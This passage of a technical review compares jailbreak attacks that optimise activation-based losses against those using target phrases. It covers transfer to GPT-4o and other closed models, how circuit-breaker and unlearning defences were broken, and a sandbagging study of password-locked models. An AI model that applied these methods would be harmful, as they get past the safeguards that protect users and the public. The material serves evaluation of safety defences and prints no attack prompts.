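Huang and colleagues took suffixes optimised on Llama 3 and tried each one on the same request with four other models. IRIS suffixes worked for 82% of requests on Vicuna, 90% on each of two Mistral models and 8% on Llama 2. GCG suffixes never worked on Llama 2. They worked for 8%, 12% and 44% of requests on the other three models, but two tables in the paper differ on which rate belongs to which model.

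The loss that does best on the attacked model can transfer worse to other models. On Llama 3, the attacked model, IRIS succeeded on 50% of requests with a refusal direction and 16% with a sparse autoencoder. When the suffixes were tried on Llama 2, the refusal-direction version succeeded on 8% and the sparse-autoencoder version on 20%.

#### GPT-4o and other closed models

For closed models, Huang and colleagues also combined IRIS with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak and repeatedly rewrites it. AutoDAN normally uses the same target-token loss as GCG. They compared this combination with SCAV, an earlier attack that trains a classifier on activations and also searches with AutoDAN. The table gives their results on GPT-4o for prompts optimised on Llama 3, and uses "suffix" for all optimised text.

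| Attack | Each suffix on its own request | Best suffix on new requests | Any of 50 suffixes succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| IRIS with GCG | Not reported | 22% | Not reported |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 56% | 70% |
| SCAV | 6% | 60% | 92% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 54% | 76% | 86% |

The paper's main result for GPT-4o is the 76% rate that AutoDAN reaches with IRIS. AutoDAN reaches 56% with its usual loss, so IRIS adds 20 points, and the rest comes from the handwritten starting point, the genetic search and the choice of the best suffix. IRIS also adds 20 points to GCG, raising it from 2% to 22%. In both cases the target text changed along with the refusal term, so neither comparison isolates the effect of using activations.

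Selecting the best of many suffixes can partly make up for a weaker loss. When each suffix is tested only on the request it was optimised for, IRIS leads AutoDAN by 52 points on GPT-4o. The lead shrinks to 20 points with the best suffix, and SCAV leads when an attack counts as successful if any of the 50 suffixes works. Choosing the best suffix also helps ordinary GCG on the models it attacks directly. Its success rate rose from 34% with individual suffixes to 88% with the best one on Llama 2, and from 2% to 18% on Llama 3. The 88% and 18% are somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues picked the suffix using the same requests on which they scored it.

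The tests on closed models used the chosen suffix on new requests. The paper describes the attacker as sending one query per request, but its definition of the best suffix seems to require trying all 50 suffixes on 50 earlier requests with the target model, which would take 2,500 queries before the attack began.

On GPT-4, the activation-based attacks made a larger difference. The best AutoDAN suffix worked on 14% of new requests, compared with 52% for IRIS with AutoDAN and 54% for SCAV. On o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, the rates were 28% for AutoDAN, 66% for IRIS with AutoDAN and 40% for SCAV. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the numbers don't indicate how well such prompts would work on current ones.

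#### How much the judge changes the rates

Huang and colleagues scored some of their transfer results with two judges. They applied the best IRIS suffix, which they had found using AdvBench requests, to 200 different requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Llama Guard 2 | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 43% |
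| GPT-4 | 32% | 26% |

The success rates under the two judges differ by 5 to 15 points, but the five models rank in the same order under both. This disagreement is much milder than in Cakar and colleagues' experiment, where changing the judge changed which loss looked best. Neither judge is consistently stricter. When an attack on o1-mini counted as successful if any of the 50 suffixes worked, the success rate was 86% under Llama Guard and 71% under the HarmBench classifier.

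Part of the difference may arise because only the HarmBench classifier checks whether a reply fulfils the particular request. One of the paper's examples of a successful jailbreak pairs a request about hacking a government database with a reply full of false claims about COVID-19. A safety classifier could reasonably label that reply unsafe, even though it doesn't answer the request. Alternatively, the example may be mislabelled.

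Huang and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. They found that Llama Guard often missed fake news articles, political speeches, and harmful replies in foreign languages, which IRIS sometimes produced. They corrected some of its mistakes by hand, but don't report whether the people doing this knew which attack had produced each reply. If they did, the corrections could have favoured one method.

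### Choosing word substitutions by their activations

Mura and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss in a word-substitution attack that doesn't use gradients. Their attack, LatentBreak, chooses words by how close they bring the prompt's hidden activations to the average for harmless prompts. A variant they built, LogitBreak, keeps a substitution if it makes an affirmative reply such as "Sure" more likely. Both use the same model to suggest words and the same check that the request keeps its meaning. Both test the prompt after each round and stop at the first success.

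The table gives their results on 50 AdvBench requests, using the HarmBench classifier. The last column shows which layer LatentBreak used.

| Model | No attack | Target phrase | Distance from harmless average | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 8% | 54% | 28 of 28 |
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 29 of 32 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 10% | 54% | 24 of 32 |
| Vicuna 13B | 24% | 30% | 72% | 11 of 40 |
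| Mistral 7B | 14% | 24% | 58% | 32 of 32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 31 of 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 32 of 32 |

On average, attacks that optimise for the target phrase succeed on 17% of requests, and those that use the activation loss succeed on 49%. This is better evidence than a gain measured by phrase matching, because the classifier checks for harmful content. Gradients can't explain the gain, because the program measures each candidate's loss directly, so the activation loss must be better at ranking candidates.

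One reason may be that replacing a few words in the prompt can't make a well-trained model likely to reply "Sure". The search can then keep reducing the target-token loss while that reply remains extremely improbable. Reducing the distance between the prompt's hidden activations and the average for harmless prompts doesn't require the model to give any particular reply.

#### The choice of layer

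LatentBreak got an advantage from tuning. Mura and colleagues tried every layer of each model on 50 AdvBench requests, possibly the same 50 as in the comparison. They chose a layer for each model based on the attack's success rate and how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were at that layer. They don't report a similar search for a better target phrase.

As a rough estimate, if all 32 layers of a model had a true success rate of 20% and their results were independent, the best layer on 50 requests would typically score about 32%, a gain of 12 points from luck alone. On Gemma, Phi-3 and Vicuna, the activation loss leads by more than 40 points, so selecting the best layer probably doesn't explain the whole lead. It could explain more of the leads on the two Llama models, which are 6 and 16 points.

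For Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3, the best layer for the activation loss was the last one, after which the model only has to convert the final position's vector into next-token probabilities. If Mura and colleagues read the activations at that position, as is usual, their loss used nearly the same information as an output loss. The activation loss's benefit on these models may come from aiming for a typical response to a harmless request instead of one fixed phrase.

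An output loss with the same aim would help to settle this, for example one that compares the model's next-token probabilities with their average over harmless prompts. Vicuna is the clearest exception, since its best layer was the eleventh of 40 and the activation loss still led by 42 points there.

#### LatentBreak against other attacks

Mura and colleagues also compared the complete LatentBreak attack with established attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. LatentBreak had a higher success rate than GCG on six of the ten models with no added defence, and a lower one on the other four. The two attacks differ in search method and search space as well as in loss, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of optimising activations.

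The strongest competitor was the Simple Adaptive Attack, which puts the request into a long handwritten template and adds a suffix chosen to make an affirmative reply more likely. It beat LatentBreak on eight of the ten models. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the success rates were 91% and 28%. So a good template with an output loss was more effective than a good activation loss with limited word changes.

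The result was different on gpt-oss-20b, the newest model in these comparisons, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. LatentBreak succeeded on 10.7% of requests, while GCG, AutoDAN, the Simple Adaptive Attack and GBDA, which all use output losses, scored zero. Plain requests succeeded 0.6% of the time. LatentBreak's rewording might matter more than its loss, and testing LogitBreak on this model would help show whether it does.

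### High success rates for subspace rerouting and FLRT

Winninger and colleagues report that subspace rerouting succeeds in 80% to 95% of cases on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, within minutes or seconds. They filtered out replies with explicit refusals, used a language model to judge whether the rest were harmful, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. These checks make the result more credible than one based only on whether replies contain refusal phrases.

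Subspace rerouting also complicates the findings of Cakar and colleagues' experiment, because its activation loss can evidently produce harmful answers on some models without a target phrase. Winninger and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and their most successful loss relied on trained probes instead of a single refusal direction. Either difference could help explain the higher rates.

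The comparison with GCG doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Winninger and colleagues used nanoGCG, a separate implementation, for the baseline, and modified the search in their own attack so that it could replace several tokens in a candidate at once. They also analysed each model to choose the layers. The reduction in time may come from the modified search and from running only part of the model, as well as from a better loss.

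FLRT's main success rates are even higher, but they do not come from an activation loss. Thompson and Sklar's appendix lists the loss for the main AdvBench experiment as the version that matches the compliant copy's output probabilities. That experiment reached 96% on Llama 2 7B, 93% on Llama 3 8B, 95% on Phi-3 mini and 99% on Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The activation version appears only in the settings for two collections of example attacks, which have no overall success rate.

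These results are therefore evidence for a richer output loss. Besides changing the loss, Thompson and Sklar let the search insert and delete tokens, used longer prompts, and ran it for 1,400 steps. They compare their 96% on Llama 2 with 56% for GCG, but the papers they compare used different judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Thompson and Sklar also used the output version of FLRT to produce a universal prompt, which they optimised on ten requests and three models. It worked on 88% to 90% of unseen requests on those models. When transferred to other models, it worked on 69% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% on GPT-4o and 3% on Llama 3 8B. Finding a prompt that works on many requests therefore doesn't require an activation loss, although Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a refusal term can help prompts transfer.

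### Which comparisons isolate the loss

Activation information helps a lot in two of the three cleanest comparisons, Huang and colleagues' addition of the refusal term and Mura and colleagues' test of LatentBreak against LogitBreak. In the third, Cakar and colleagues' runs of GCG, it helps little once a classifier checks the replies.

A possible reason is that the two successful attacks have another way to keep the prompt on the subject. IRIS still has a target reply about the request, and LatentBreak checks that each substitution preserves the meaning. Cakar and colleagues' losses have neither. Subspace rerouting is a partial counterexample because it also lacks such a check, yet its reported success rates are high. However, some of its suffixes did change the subject.

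| Comparison | Model | Search method | Losses | Judge | Budget | Isolates the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-Guided GCG and GCG | Llama 2 7B | GCG | Target phrase or refusal direction | Phrase matching and two classifiers | 200 steps, one suffix per loss | Yes |
| IRIS with the standard phrase and GCG | Llama 3 8B | GCG | Target phrase, with or without a refusal term | Llama Guard 2, some manual corrections | 500 steps, 50 suffixes | Apparently |
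| Complete IRIS on closed models | Suffixes from Llama 3 8B | GCG or AutoDAN | Target phrase, or new target with a refusal term | Llama Guard 2 or HarmBench classifier | 500 steps for GCG, 100 for AutoDAN | No, the target text changes too |
| LatentBreak and LogitBreak | Seven models up to 13B | Word substitution | Harmless average or target phrase | HarmBench classifier | Up to 30 rounds | Yes, but with a tuned layer |
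| LatentBreak and GCG | Ten models | Different for each attack | Harmless average or target phrase | HarmBench classifier | Up to 30 rounds or 500 steps | No |
| Subspace rerouting and GCG | Four models, 1B to 3B | Modified GCG or nanoGCG | Mainly probes and directions, or target phrase | Language model and manual checks | Seconds to minutes for rerouting | No |
| FLRT's main results | Four models, up to 8B | Insertions, deletions and swaps | Output probabilities of a compliant copy | GPT-4o | 1,400 steps | No activation loss |

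All three of the cleaner comparisons test the activation loss against an output loss that targets a fixed affirmative phrase. None tests it against a stronger output loss, such as one based on the judge's expected score or the probabilities of a compliant copy of the model. FLRT would suit such a test well because its two versions can share the same search, compliant copy and forced opening, but Thompson and Sklar don't report success rates for both.

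The cleaner comparisons also use fairly old models. Cakar and colleagues published in 2026 but tested their activation losses only on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and the other two comparisons use models released in 2023 and 2024. The result on gpt-oss-20b hints that activation losses may still be useful on newer models, but only an experiment that keeps LatentBreak's word substitutions and changes the loss could confirm this.

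## Tests against circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for that situation. The method is to train the model so that its activations change sharply when it processes harmful text, which is meant to stop it from completing the answer.

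In their developers' tests, circuit breakers reduced the success rates of most attacks on Llama 3 to a few per cent. By August 2024, two groups had reported breaking the defence, one using an activation loss and the other using the ordinary target phrase.

### How circuit breakers change the model

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safety restrictions. They removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench requests, because they planned to test the defence on HarmBench. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake.

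Llama 3 8B needed changes to both training sets. It already refuses many harmful requests, so its activations on such a request may be those of a model about to refuse, which the training should leave unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests that had prompted them, so that the model would process harmful text without preparing to refuse. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set.

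The training program runs each text through two models. One is the original and the other is a copy that is being fine-tuned with LoRA. Let h_orig and h_cb be their activations at the same layer and token. On the circuit breaker set, training lowers the rerouting loss

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_orig, h_cb)),

and on the retain set it lowers the retain loss

L_retain = ‖h_orig − h_cb‖.

The copy starts identical to the original, so the cosine between their activations starts at 1. If the original activation is (3, 4), training can bring the rerouting loss to zero by moving the copy's activation to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to it. The point (−3, −4) also has a loss of zero, because the maximum turns a negative cosine into zero. So does (40, −30), because a cosine doesn't depend on length. The loss therefore pushes the activation away from its original direction without specifying where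 it should go.

Zou and colleagues also tried losses that push activations towards random vectors. On Llama 3, training failed with two of these losses. With a third, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the perpendicular version.

The full loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α(t/2T) L_retain,

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. At the start all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, the ratio is three to one, and by the end the two weights are equal. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100.

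Circuit-breaker training applies the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to the tokens of both the request and the answer. Only layers 0 to 20 have LoRA additions, so the later layers are the same in the original and defended models.

#### What happens to the activations

To check that the training worked, Zou and colleagues gave the original and defended versions of Llama 3 the beginning of a harmful answer and compared their activations. These were still similar at layer 5, but their cosine similarity changed greatly from layer 10 onwards. The defended model's activations also often became much longer, although nothing in the loss rewards greater length. In one example the increase was slight at layer 10 and clear at layer 20.

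The activations don't always change before the model starts writing. In a test on Mistral 7B with a disguised keyword, they changed only after generation had begun. Zou and colleagues report that a model under attack commonly starts on a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before revealing anything harmful. A suffix can therefore make the model write "Sure, here is" and still fail as a jailbreak, because the defence acts later in the reply.

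Longer activations could also weaken the gradients that an attack relies on. These models rescale the residual stream before each attention block and MLP, so a one-unit change to an activation of length 50 alters the rescaled vector only a tenth as much as the same change to an activation of length 5. Gradients passing back through the last layers would shrink in proportion, unless earlier layers amplified the input's effect by a similar factor. Smaller gradients would slow a search whose steps are proportional to the gradient. GCG should be less affected because it only ranks token swaps, and scaling every estimate equally doesn't change the ranking. Zou and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this is only a possible mechanism.

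### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench requests. They scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier and checked its labels by hand. The table gives attack success rates with and without circuit breakers (CB).

| Attack | What guides the attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with CB | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
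| Handwritten jailbreaks | Human judgement | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Nothing | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled opening | Nothing | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| PAIR | A judge's scores | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP-T | A judge's scores | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| AutoDAN | Target phrase | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | Target phrase | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
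| Embedding-space attack | Target phrase | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Fixed edit to activations | A precomputed direction | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

GCG, AutoDAN and the embedding-space attack use token forcing, but several of the other attacks compute no loss. The prefilled opening, for instance, is just "Sure, here's" and a restatement of the request, placed at the start of the model's reply. Thompson and Sklar later wrote that all of these attacks use token forcing, which is true of only some of them.

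The fixed edit acts on activations. Zou and colleagues found directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts and added them at ten layers while the model answered. But the edit is the same for every request and doesn't search for a prompt. None of the tests used an activation loss to find a prompt.

Circuit breakers protected against many attacks that were not used in training. Zou and colleagues compared Mistral with circuit breakers to the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded slightly less often against the GCG-trained model, on 7.8% of requests, but the average success rate across all attacks was 31.7% for that model and 9.8% for Mistral with circuit breakers. The researchers also attacked a version of Mistral that accepts images, by optimising small changes to an image to produce an affirmative reply. Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful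 prompts that this model complied with from 91.0% to 14.3%.

The embedding-space attack succeeded on 80.4% of requests without the defence but only 9.6% with it. This drop should have raised suspicion, because the attack can set the added input vectors to any values. Athalye and colleagues had listed the failure of an unlimited attack as a sign of gradient masking, though a badly configured attack would also have a low success rate.

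### Other target phrases and activation matching

In July 2024 Thompson and Sklar, working as Confirm Labs, tested the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers soon after its release. Their short post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), covers the defence's effect on harmless requests and two kinds of attack.

"Breaking Circuit Breakers" reports two attacks on the model. The first still used token forcing, but the target phrase was the first item of the harmful answer instead of a general expression of agreement. The report called the model moderately vulnerable to this attack. The second was the activation version of FLRT, which searches for a prompt that brings the model's activations close to those of a compliant copy. The report found that this attack broke the model easily, even when the prompt also had to be fluent text, and called the model highly vulnerable to it.

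The evidence for both attacks is thin. According to a commenter, the researchers used a single request both to choose the new target phrase and to test it, and the reply did not dispute this. The post's summary gives neither a success rate nor a number of requests for activation matching. Thompson and Sklar mention only, in the FLRT paper's review of related work, that the defended model was not robust in initial experiments. The researchers' descriptions, "high" and "moderate", are therefore not enough to calculate how much better the activation loss did.

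Besides using a different loss from the first attack, the second attack, FLRT, forces the first few tokens of a reply and uses a more flexible search, so its success can't be credited to optimising activations alone.

#### Why matching might suit this defence

A plausible reason for activation matching to work well here is that FLRT's activation loss is usually computed at layer 20, and circuit breakers leave the later layers unchanged. If a prompt gave the defended model the same layer-20 activations, at every position, that the original model has while writing a harmful answer, the remaining layers would continue that answer just as the original model would. The targeted activations would still produce the behaviour, which is one of the two conditions for an activation loss to help.

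The activation loss also covers more of the model's reply, where circuit breakers often take effect, whereas a target phrase of three or four words measures only whether the reply begins as intended. Any loss that covers more of the reply has this advantage, including one based on output probabilities, so the advantage is not by itself a reason to favour activations.

The condition about gradient masking is harder to meet because an activation loss avoids masking only in the layers after the one where it is computed, and circuit breakers change weights only in layers 0 to 20. A loss at layer 20 would avoid the shrinking of gradients in later layers, but not any masking that the changed weights cause.

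#### The discussion with commenters

The commenter who raised the sample size argued that the experiment didn't support much of a conclusion. They also said that the successful target phrase required a person or another model to write a plausible start to the answer, and that developers could easily train against such openings. One of the researchers replied that finding the phrase had been very easy, since it was the fourth they tried. The researcher doubted that training would solve the problem, because there are so many plausible openings and no model they had seen came close to resisting them all.

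Another commenter argued that one failure is informative about a defence's worst-case performance. The first commenter agreed that it showed something, but was more interested in how much extra work the defence creates for an attacker. They would consider it a very strong result for circuit breakers if GCG needed four times as many runs per success and still worked inconsistently. They also warned that an apparent jailbreak often fails on requests that need detailed technical knowledge.

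The disagreement is partly about what "breaking" a defence means. A single success proves that the defence can fail, but comparing two losses requires success rates and compute use over many requests, and the post provides neither.

#### How much the model refuses

Circuit breakers also increased refusals of harmless requests. Zou and colleagues found that they raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a much larger increase, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious.

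When asked about the difference, one of the researchers ran both tests. On 200 WildChat requests, the refusal rate rose from 5.5% to 9%, close to what Zou and colleagues found. On OR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of requests and GPT-4o refused 1.5%, so the model with circuit breakers was an outlier. For example, it refused to help with a medical emergency when the user asked for treatment "without breaking the law".

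A commenter questioned whether refusing suspiciously worded requests is a flaw. One of the researchers replied that it affects how to interpret the low attack success rates, because a model can resist more attacks simply by refusing more requests of every kind. The improvement looked smaller to them in that light, but they still considered circuit breakers a major step forward. Comparisons of defences should therefore also report refusal rates on borderline harmless requests.

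### Repairing the embedding-space attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested the embedding-space attack that had looked surprisingly weak. They used the original code and the same judge but made three changes, without tuning any settings.

| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with CB | Llama 3 8B with CB |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
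| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The original result was at least roughly reproducible. A researcher ran the embedding-space attack on the defended Mistral model and got 18.3%, as reported in the unreviewed write-up *attacking circuit breaker*.

Schwinn and Geisler first changed the optimiser. The original attack moved each number in the input vectors in proportion to its gradient, and they found its results depended heavily on the step size. They switched to signed gradient descent, which moves every number by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. With gradients of 0.001 and −0.002 and a step size of 1, the original method moves the two numbers by 0.001 and 0.002, while the signed method moves each by 1. If circuit breakers shrink the gradient without changing its signs, the signed method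 is unaffected. This explanation would fit with the longer activations, but they didn't test it.

The second change was to the starting text. The original attack began from the embeddings of a row of "x" tokens, and the defended models produced the target phrase but then continued with more "x" tokens. The search had reached its objective in these cases, so uninformative gradients can't have been the problem. Instead, the target phrase was a poor measure of success. Schwinn and Geisler started from an ordinary sentence asking the model to comply, and this was enough to make the same phrase a useful target.

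The third change was to collect a reply every five steps, 20 for each request, and count the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. This raised the success rate from just over half to 100%, partly because the attack had more chances. An attacker can also generate 20 replies, so the higher figure is a fair measure of whether the defence holds against a persistent attacker.

Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the replies and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, although other replies to the same request were harmful. Of 20 replies that the judge had counted as failures, three were harmful. Errors by the judge therefore don't seem to explain the result. The same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers, so the defence gave no measurable protection against an attack this strong.

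#### An activation loss was not necessary

None of the three changes altered the loss. Zou and colleagues say their embedding-space attack uses the same loss as GCG, and Schwinn and Geisler still refer to a target string that the model should produce. Schwinn and Geisler's attack therefore used a target-token loss, and it broke both defended models on every request.

Schwinn and Geisler's result shows that the target-token loss still provided enough information to direct a search in embedding space against circuit breakers. Read alone, Thompson and Sklar's post could suggest that circuit breakers fail because they hide useful information from output-based losses and activations recover it. If their report is accurate, a larger attack that included an activation loss broke the defence, but neither group showed that the activation loss was necessary.

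The two experiments searched different spaces, though. Schwinn and Geisler's input vectors don't have to correspond to text, whereas Thompson and Sklar produced prompts that someone could type. An output loss could work in embedding space but fail for tokens. Geisler and colleagues' later work makes this less likely, since their judge-based output loss reached 23% on Llama 3 with circuit breakers while searching over real tokens. No comparable figure exists for activation matching, so it is unknown whether it would do better under the same conditions.

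Some attacks on the defence did not optimise a loss. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators were finding it vulnerable to handwritten jailbreaks that made simple changes to a request's formatting. A commenter on Thompson and Sklar's post pointed to a claim that someone had jailbroken Cygnet, a more heavily defended model from the group that developed circuit breakers, within three hours.

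### Suffixes from the undefended model

Huang and colleagues optimised prompts only on ordinary Llama 3 8B, then tried each one on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral defended with circuit breakers. As in their tests on closed models, they chose the best of 50 prompts for each defended model and applied it to 50 new AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| Attack on ordinary Llama 3 | Loss | Llama 3 8B with CB | Mistral 7B with CB |
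|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Target phrase | 34% | 70% |
| SCAV | Activation classifier | 10% | 66% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | Target reply and refusal direction | 46% | 56% |
| IRIS with GCG | Target reply and refusal direction | 74% | 90% |

IRIS with GCG has the highest rates, at 74% and 90%. Huang and colleagues do not report results for ordinary GCG on these two models, so it is unclear how much of those rates comes from the refusal term.

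AutoDAN was tested both with and without IRIS, but the results are inconclusive. Adding IRIS raised the success rate by 12 percentage points on Llama 3 and lowered it by 14 on Mistral. With 50 requests, the standard error of such a difference is about 10 percentage points if the two samples are treated as independent, so chance could explain either change. SCAV, which also uses activations, did worse than AutoDAN on both models. These experiments don't show a consistent advantage against circuit breakers for losses that include activations.

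AutoDAN with its ordinary loss scored zero on both defended models in Zou and colleagues' evaluation, but prompts it found on the undefended model scored 34% and 70% in Huang and colleagues' tests. One possible explanation is gradient masking or a similar problem, in which effective prompts exist but a search on the defended model doesn't find them. AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, so in its case the problem would have to be the loss itself. Another possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues tried 50 prompts on the defended model before choosing one. Picking the best of many suffixes had also greatly increased GCG's success on ordinary models. The two studies also used different requests and judges.

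The choice of judge may matter more for this defence than for most, because a model with circuit breakers can begin a harmful answer and then lapse into nonsense. A safety classifier might label that reply unsafe even though it is useless. Huang and colleagues also ran a test on 200 HarmBench requests, using the HarmBench classifier to check whether each reply carried out the request. The best prompt from IRIS with AutoDAN succeeded on 25% of requests for Llama 3 with circuit breakers, compared with 46% in the earlier test. When an attack counted as successful if any of the 50 prompts worked, the rate was 65%. The requests also differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the drop from 46%, so the effect of the judge alone is uncertain.

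Huang and colleagues compare the 25% for IRIS with the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues found for GCG. The difference is striking, especially because IRIS never computed a gradient on the defended model. It is evidence that the original evaluation was too optimistic, but it gives little indication of which change mattered, because the two tests differ in the loss, the search method, the starting text and the way of choosing prompts.

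### Attacks over several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single user message. Later work has focused more on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacking program leads the model towards a harmful answer over several messages. A judge model scores each reply, and the program uses the score to revise its next message.

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against multi-turn attacks that use a judge's scores as feedback. The system rewrites each reply before the attacker sees it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording so that the judge's score becomes misleading. The researchers found that combining D-Judge with circuit breakers gave more protection than either alone, so circuit breakers on their own must have missed some attacks that the rewriting prevented.

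These attacks use a judge's assessment of the model's text, so this is another case where information from the output was enough to get past the defence some of the time. Gong and colleagues expect D-Judge to be ineffective against prompts already optimised on another model, because such an attack doesn't need feedback from the defended system. Huang and colleagues' attack was mostly of this kind, except for the trials used to choose the best prompt.

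### Fixed edits and fixed targets

The most recent evidence, from August 2026, comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied models trained to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They edited activations to try to recover the correct answers without the password.

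Their edit, reference-grafting, is directional ablation with one more step. If v is a direction of length one that separates locked from unlocked activations, the edit is

h′ = h − (v·h) v + t v.

The edit replaces the component along v with t, that component's average value when the model has the password. If v is horizontal and t is 5, the edit turns (3, 4) into (5, 4). Ablation is the special case where t is zero.

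The replacement value can decide whether the edit works. In a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the component was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As Le and colleagues raised the component from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around 61% of the way, at a value of about 31. Setting the component to zero, which is 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. Grafting with the value from unlocked activations recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on eleven models.

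Le and colleagues then added circuit breakers to a password-locked model, and none of their fixed edits restored the hidden ability. One kind of edit recovered nothing even though it reproduced the overall arrangement of the unlocked activations. They attribute this to the model rerouting its activations again each time it runs, so that the layers after an edit undo its effect. Similarly, in Zou and colleagues' evaluation, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of a fixed edit on Llama 3 from 91.2% to 8.7%.

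#### What this means for activation losses

Many activation losses have the same kind of target as these edits, such as a component of zero along the refusal direction or the average activation of harmless prompts. Researchers often compute the target on a model without the defence and then use it for every request. The sandbagging result shows that on a model with circuit breakers, activations can match such a target without the behaviour returning. A search could therefore reach a very low loss and still produce a prompt that fails.

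The rerouting loss makes this more likely because it trains each harmful activation to become perpendicular to its own original value, without sending them all in one direction. There may then be no single vector that reverses the change for every input. A target that depends on the request and on each token of the reply, as in FLRT, avoids this problem. Reading a layer after the last one that the defence altered also avoids it, since no later rerouting can undo the match.

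But a model's resistance to an edit is a poor guide to whether it will resist a prompt search with the same target. The edit changes a few components and leaves the prompt as it was, whereas a new suffix changes the computation from the first layer onwards and may prevent the rerouting from starting. IRIS searched for prompts that would bring activations to zero along a direction computed on the undefended model, and some of these prompts still worked on models with circuit breakers. A single one succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, almost three times the rate for Zou and colleagues' fixed edit.

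## Tests against other defences that work on activations

Circuit breakers belong to a larger family of defences that change or read activations. Some push activations towards noise when a hazardous topic comes up, some train the model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, and some check activations for signs of an attack as the model runs. Researchers have run prompt searches against several of these defences, but few of the searches used an activation loss.

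### Unlearning that replaces activations with noise

Unlearning is more ambitious than safety training, because it aims to remove the knowledge a model would need to answer a harmful request. One such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations become noise when it processes hazardous text.

The training uses a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of harmless texts. Let h(t) be the activation of the model in training at token t, at one of its early layers, and let h_orig(t) be the original model's activation at the same place. The vector n is random noise that stays fixed throughout training, and the number c sets its size. The loss is

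L = (mean of ‖h(t) − c n‖² over the forget set) + α (mean of ‖h(t) − h_orig(t)‖² over the retain set).

Suppose that c n is (0, 10) and one forget token and one retain token both start with the activation (3, 4). The forget token contributes 3² + 6² = 45 to the loss and the retain token contributes nothing. Training can lower the loss by moving the forget token's activation to (0, 10) and leaving the retain token's activation where it is.

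Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr trained with RMU and found that the method is very sensitive to keywords. Once a word triggers the noise, it distorts the activations of every later token in the prompt, and the model writes gibberish.

They measured the remaining knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology from WMDP, a benchmark released with RMU. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal could not hide what the model knew. RMU lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only one point.

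#### Does RMU mask gradients?

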